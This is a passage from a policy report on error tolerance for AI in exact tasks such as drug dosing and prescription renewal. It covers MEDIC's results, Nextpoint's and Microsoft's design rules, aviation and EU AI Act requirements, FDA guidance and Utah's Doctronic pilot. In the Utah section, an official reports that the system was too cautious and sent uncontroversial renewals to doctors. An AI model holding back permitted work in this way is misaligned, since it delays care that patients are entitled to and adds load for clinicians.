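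The researchers compared MEDIC with a language model trained on 1.5 million past directions. Across 1,200 prescriptions, the language model made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC, but on the roughly 80% that MEDIC answered, it made 0.58 times as many. About 60% of the language model's errors therefore came from the prescriptions that MEDIC declined. MEDIC did better overall because it declined the hard cases, while the language model answered them with misleadingly high confidence. Combining the language model with MEDIC's rules for stopping might have worked better than either system.

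The invented dosing service looks optimistic next to MEDIC, which had to decline about 20% of cases, not 5%, to avoid a similar share of errors. If the dosing service also had to decline 20%, its 40 remaining errors would be among 80,000 answers, or exactly 1 in 2,000, and pharmacists would have 20,000 declined orders to handle each year. The 20% is approximate because Amazon rounded it for confidentiality.

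In live use, near misses were 33% lower with MEDIC than with the pharmacy's previous system. A near miss is an error that a pharmacist catches before it reaches the patient. This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and near misses could also fall if pharmacists trusted the suggestions more and caught fewer errors. MEDIC's second function, which flagged technicians' mistakes, caught 95.1% of past errors in a test but performed differently in live use, so a hospital should not assume that a catch rate measured on past errors will hold.

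### Organisations' written rules

Nextpoint, which makes software for handling evidence in lawsuits, decides where to use AI by considering what would happen if an output were wrong 2% to 5% of the time. Its *Accuracy Tolerance Principle* allows AI if people review the output before acting on it, and requires conventional software if the output goes straight into another system. AI may extract text from documents, summarise transcripts, index documents for search, classify them and comment on code. It may not number pages of evidence, calculate bills, change case databases, route events between systems or migrate data.

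Nextpoint's rule is easy to apply because it depends on who uses the output and whether they can correct mistakes. Nextpoint also advises developers to check how accurate the current manual process is, but the rule doesn't account for how many errors reviewers miss. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 19% of those, as pharmacists working alone did in Lester and colleagues' trial, nearly 1 in 100 outputs is still wrong after review. The rule is also unclear for drug doses, because a nurse sees each dose before the patient swallows it, but nobody can take it back afterward.

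The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, lists summaries, presentations and administrative work as potentially useful tasks for AI. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that turns up new information a judge can't verify independently, but says AI may help remind judges of material they would recognise as correct. This is close to the second step of the decision order, because the tool is acceptable when the user can check its answer.

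*Deterministic flow control for LLM agents*, from the healthcare company Doccla, recommends that ordinary code control the order of steps, validate answers and keep records, while the model only interprets language. Doccla labels the technique "Assess" and gives no results.

Microsoft has published both a rule and results for a system that summarises industrial shift logs. *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a first version in which a model wrote the whole summary. Every output had the correct file format, but none had content in every required section. An incoming crew could have taken an empty list of pending tasks to mean that no tasks were pending.

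The developers then checked whether the value of each summary field was already in the log. More than half of the values were, including times and severity levels. Software now copies those values, and the model fills in only the fields that need interpretation, such as the event type. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and records the discrepancy.

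The share of summaries with all the required sections rose from 0% to 47%. Every remaining failure came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The developers then made the software state what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 73% and then 100%.

These results come from only 15 invented logs, so a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The developers also used failures on these logs to improve the system, which makes the final score weaker evidence. The 100% score means that each required section contained something, and separate tests confirmed that the copied fields matched the log. Neither result measures how often the model's own interpretations were right.

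## What regulators require

A regulator can set a numerical reliability threshold that a system must meet, prescribe how developers build and test the system, or hold someone responsible for the result. Very few rules for AI set such a threshold, so a hospital that wants to know how often a dosing service is allowed to be wrong will rarely find the answer in law.

### Rules that set a number

With a numerical limit, developers and buyers know exactly what counts as good enough, and developers can choose how to reach it. US rules for the glucose sensors that guide automatic insulin pumps set precise limits of this kind. For sensor readings below 70 mg/dL, the maker must show that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of a blood measurement and more than 98% are within 40 mg/dL. The lower confidence limit, not just the observed score, must exceed these percentages, so a lucky result in a small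 test isn't enough. A stricter rule covers the most dangerous errors, allowing no case in the test where the sensor reads below 70 and the blood measurement is above 180.

Numerical reliability thresholds for AI usually apply to a single product. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The targets set before its trial were to catch more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. The program achieved 87.2% and 90.7%.

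No regulator seems to have set a general error limit for language models on exact tasks. The US consumer group Consumer Reports has a standard for AI financial products that covers rounding, currency conversion and compound interest. The group expects companies to monitor error rates but does not specify what rate is too high. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for reactor computers, but this requirement does not limit wrong answers.

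Numerical limits are rare partly because no single figure suits every use. Missing 13% of cases may be acceptable in an eye test that patients repeat every year, but a service that got 13% of doses wrong would be useless. Developers can also meet a limit on wrong answers by having the software decline every difficult order, so a regulator would have to limit the share declined too. No practical test can show that software meets the very low failure rates that aviation demands.

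### Rigour instead of a failure rate

Aviation regulators exempt software from the numerical targets they set for other parts of an aircraft. They rely mainly on DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA. Engineers work out the worst effect a software failure could have, and this determines how much evidence the developer must produce.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that need an independent check | What tests must exercise |
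|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition that can change a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set coverage of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

A typical objective is to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. Level A requires the strictest testing. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if a dose is above the limit and the patient is either a child or has weak kidneys. Testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own. This takes at least four tests, while testing every combination would take eight.

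DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, states that meeting one of its software levels does not imply any failure rate, so engineers can't take a rate from the level to use in the aircraft's safety calculations. The standard relies on reviews, tests and tracing code to requirements. This approach suits conventional code because each fault has a fixed place where a reviewer or a test can find it. Tracing also exposes code that no requirement explains.

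The process can still fail if the requirements or the severity grade is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software met its requirements, but those requirements let it act on a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct the problem in time.

DO-178C also works badly for machine learning. A model's behavior depends mostly on the numbers it learned in training, and much the same code processes those numbers for every input. Testing a single dose order could run nearly all of that code and show almost nothing about how the model will handle the next order.

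The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a process it calls learning assurance. In a 2024 concept paper, it asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep separate data for the final test. They must also estimate how well the test results will carry over to new cases, and retest the model on the hardware that will run it. EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for AI in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that stay fixed once in service from those that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses.

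The dosing service's developer could borrow much of this. It could limit the operating conditions to typed orders for drugs on a fixed list and patients who weigh between 2 and 150 kg, and have the software send any other order to a pharmacist.

### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems choose their own accuracy thresholds. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but it doesn't define "appropriate". Developers must declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance.

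This approach is reasonable for a law that covers exam marking, border control and medical devices. A declared figure also gives buyers something to check. But a developer could choose a flattering metric, such as accuracy on typed orders when many real ones are handwritten. The Act also leaves out many tasks that demand exact correctness. Its high-risk list includes tools that help judges research the law, but not tools that help lawyers write briefs.

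Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline and in October 2025 adopted emergency measures to finish the main standards by late 2026. The standard on accuracy will probably explain how to choose and report metrics rather than set a common pass mark, which would have the same problem as one in the Act itself.

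The delay was one of the main reasons for amending the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August. The trade association Leaseurope says those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so a dosing service that counts as a medical device would have until August 2028. The European Commission can also limit the Act's application where a sector's own law has similar AI requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

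### Making someone answerable

A regulator can also make someone pay or lose a licence when the result is wrong, without specifying a method or an error rate. Courts do this when they sanction lawyers for false citations. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless.

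The best argument for this approach is that the regulator does not have to know what error rate is achievable or foresee how a system will fail. Developers who expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it, including in ways no rule covers.

Liability works only if someone notices the error and traces it to its source. If patients and hospitals trace one in ten harmful doses to the dosing service, its developer pays for only a tenth of the harm. Liability also comes too late for the first patients harmed. The person held responsible for an error may have had little chance to prevent it, like a nurse who has to approve hundreds of plausible doses in a shift.

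### Dosing software under US guidance

The FDA relies partly on clinicians' responsibility when it decides which software to regulate. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains when such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. It must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
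2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision instead of directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA treats software that advises patients or their carers as a medical device. One example is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. The program fails the third criterion for exemption because its user is not a health professional, and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

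The hospitals' dosing service is harder to classify. Nurses count as health professionals, but the service returns one dose instead of a list of options, and a treatment output that specific probably fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A dose that follows from a fixed prescription and the patient's weight might qualify. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

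To meet the fourth criterion, the service could show the nurse the order, the weight and its date, the dosing rule and the calculation. The FDA also recommends flagging missing or unexpected data and describing the studies that tested the software. It considers the criterion unmet for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check. The same service could therefore count as a regulated device in a resuscitation room but not on an ordinary ward.

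Under this approach, a clinician who can review an answer may still miss an error in it. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and notes that urgency makes it worse, but its guidance sets no standard for how many errors the clinician must catch. A regulator could ask developers to plant errors and measure what share of them clinicians catch.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a compromise in which an AI system is given more independence as doctors review its work. In January 2026 the state launched a programme that lets a system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew any of 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The system can't start a treatment, change one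 or renew a controlled drug.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. It sends complicated cases to a doctor. The doctors' review of the other cases has three phases:

- **First 250 patients:** A doctor reviews every decision before a prescription goes to the pharmacy.
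- **Next 1,000 patients:** A doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- **From then on:** Doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

This plan produces evidence from real patients while a doctor can still stop a mistake. The state can end the agreement at any time, and Doctronic must send monthly reports on approvals, refusals, complaints and how often doctors agree with the system. But the review plan lists the measures but not the scores Doctronic must reach to enter the next phase.

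The early phases are also too small to confirm a low error rate. If each patient makes one request, 250 cases without a harmful decision show only that the rate is below 1.2%. If all 1,250 cases were free of harmful decisions, this limit would fall to about 0.25%. Later reviews could easily miss a problem. If the system approves 1,000 renewals a month and five are harmful, a review of 5% of them has only about a 23% chance of including any of the harmful ones.

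Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026), but that figure comes from 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the Utah programme, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the recommendations. The state has since started an independent review.

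The remaining 9% may not be errors, because renewing a prescription takes judgement. Slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agreed with the system as often as with each other. This is reassuring about ordinary cases, but agreement is too crude a measure to detect a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000. As with potassium doses, grading each disagreement by the harm it could cause is more useful, and Doctronic has done some of this. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and disagreements whose risk ranged from none to minor-to-moderate.

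Doctors' groups object to both the idea and the way the state introduced it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Interviewed for *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the head of the licensing board makes a similar point about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

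Supporters reply that most Utah counties have too few primary care doctors, and that patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, told Perrone that the system had been too cautious and often sent uncontroversial cases to doctors. The state removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the state will not discipline a doctor who had no direct contact with the patient merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI approved. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello says courts have not settled who is liable in such cases, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide.

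In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every refill, though Doctronic expected to fully automate them soon. Utah has meanwhile expanded the experiment. In October it let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports four pilots, including one from Legion Health that renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs.

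### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could ask each developer to state an error rate, justify it and report whether the system continues to meet it. The regulator would then not have to choose one rate for every product. The table shows what the dosing service's developer might submit.

| Requirement | What the developer might submit |
|---|---|
| A stated rate | At most 1 wrong dose in 2,000 answers and 5% of orders declined, with separate limits for groups such as newborns |
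| The test behind it | A random sample of 33,900 orders with at most 10 errors, and how pharmacists set the reference answers |
| A severity grading | If given, one in ten wrong doses would do serious harm and three in ten moderate harm |
| Re-testing after changes | Results from the old and new versions on the same fresh orders, before each release |
| Error reports | Monthly audits of 500 doses, and every seriously wrong dose that anyone finds |

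Developers can fairly object to the amount of work. If two pharmacists each spend a minute on every order, the test takes 1,130 hours of their time. That seems reasonable for a service that computes 100,000 doses a year, especially if several hospitals with similar orders share the result. The regulator could accept a smaller test for a system whose errors do less harm. Confirming an error rate of 1 in 300 takes about 900 error-free cases.

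Frequent updates are hard to manage when a developer depends on another company's model, because the developer can't always control when it changes. The developer can insist on a fixed version in the contract, or test the new version before switching to it. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices seek advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without applying again.

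Some developers will worry that publishing errors invites lawsuits and makes the most careful companies look the worst, since they find more of their own mistakes. A common audit method would make companies' figures easier to compare. Regulators could also protect people who report errors promptly. US aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA get limited protection from penalties.

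Regulators have good reason to ask more of software than of doctors, who don't have to submit an error rate before prescribing. Software is much easier to test, and its mistakes can repeat in every hospital that uses it. But a strict limit could keep out a system that is safer than current practice. To avoid this, regulators could also ask for the human baseline and allow a system that misses its target if it clearly does less harm than the process it would replace.
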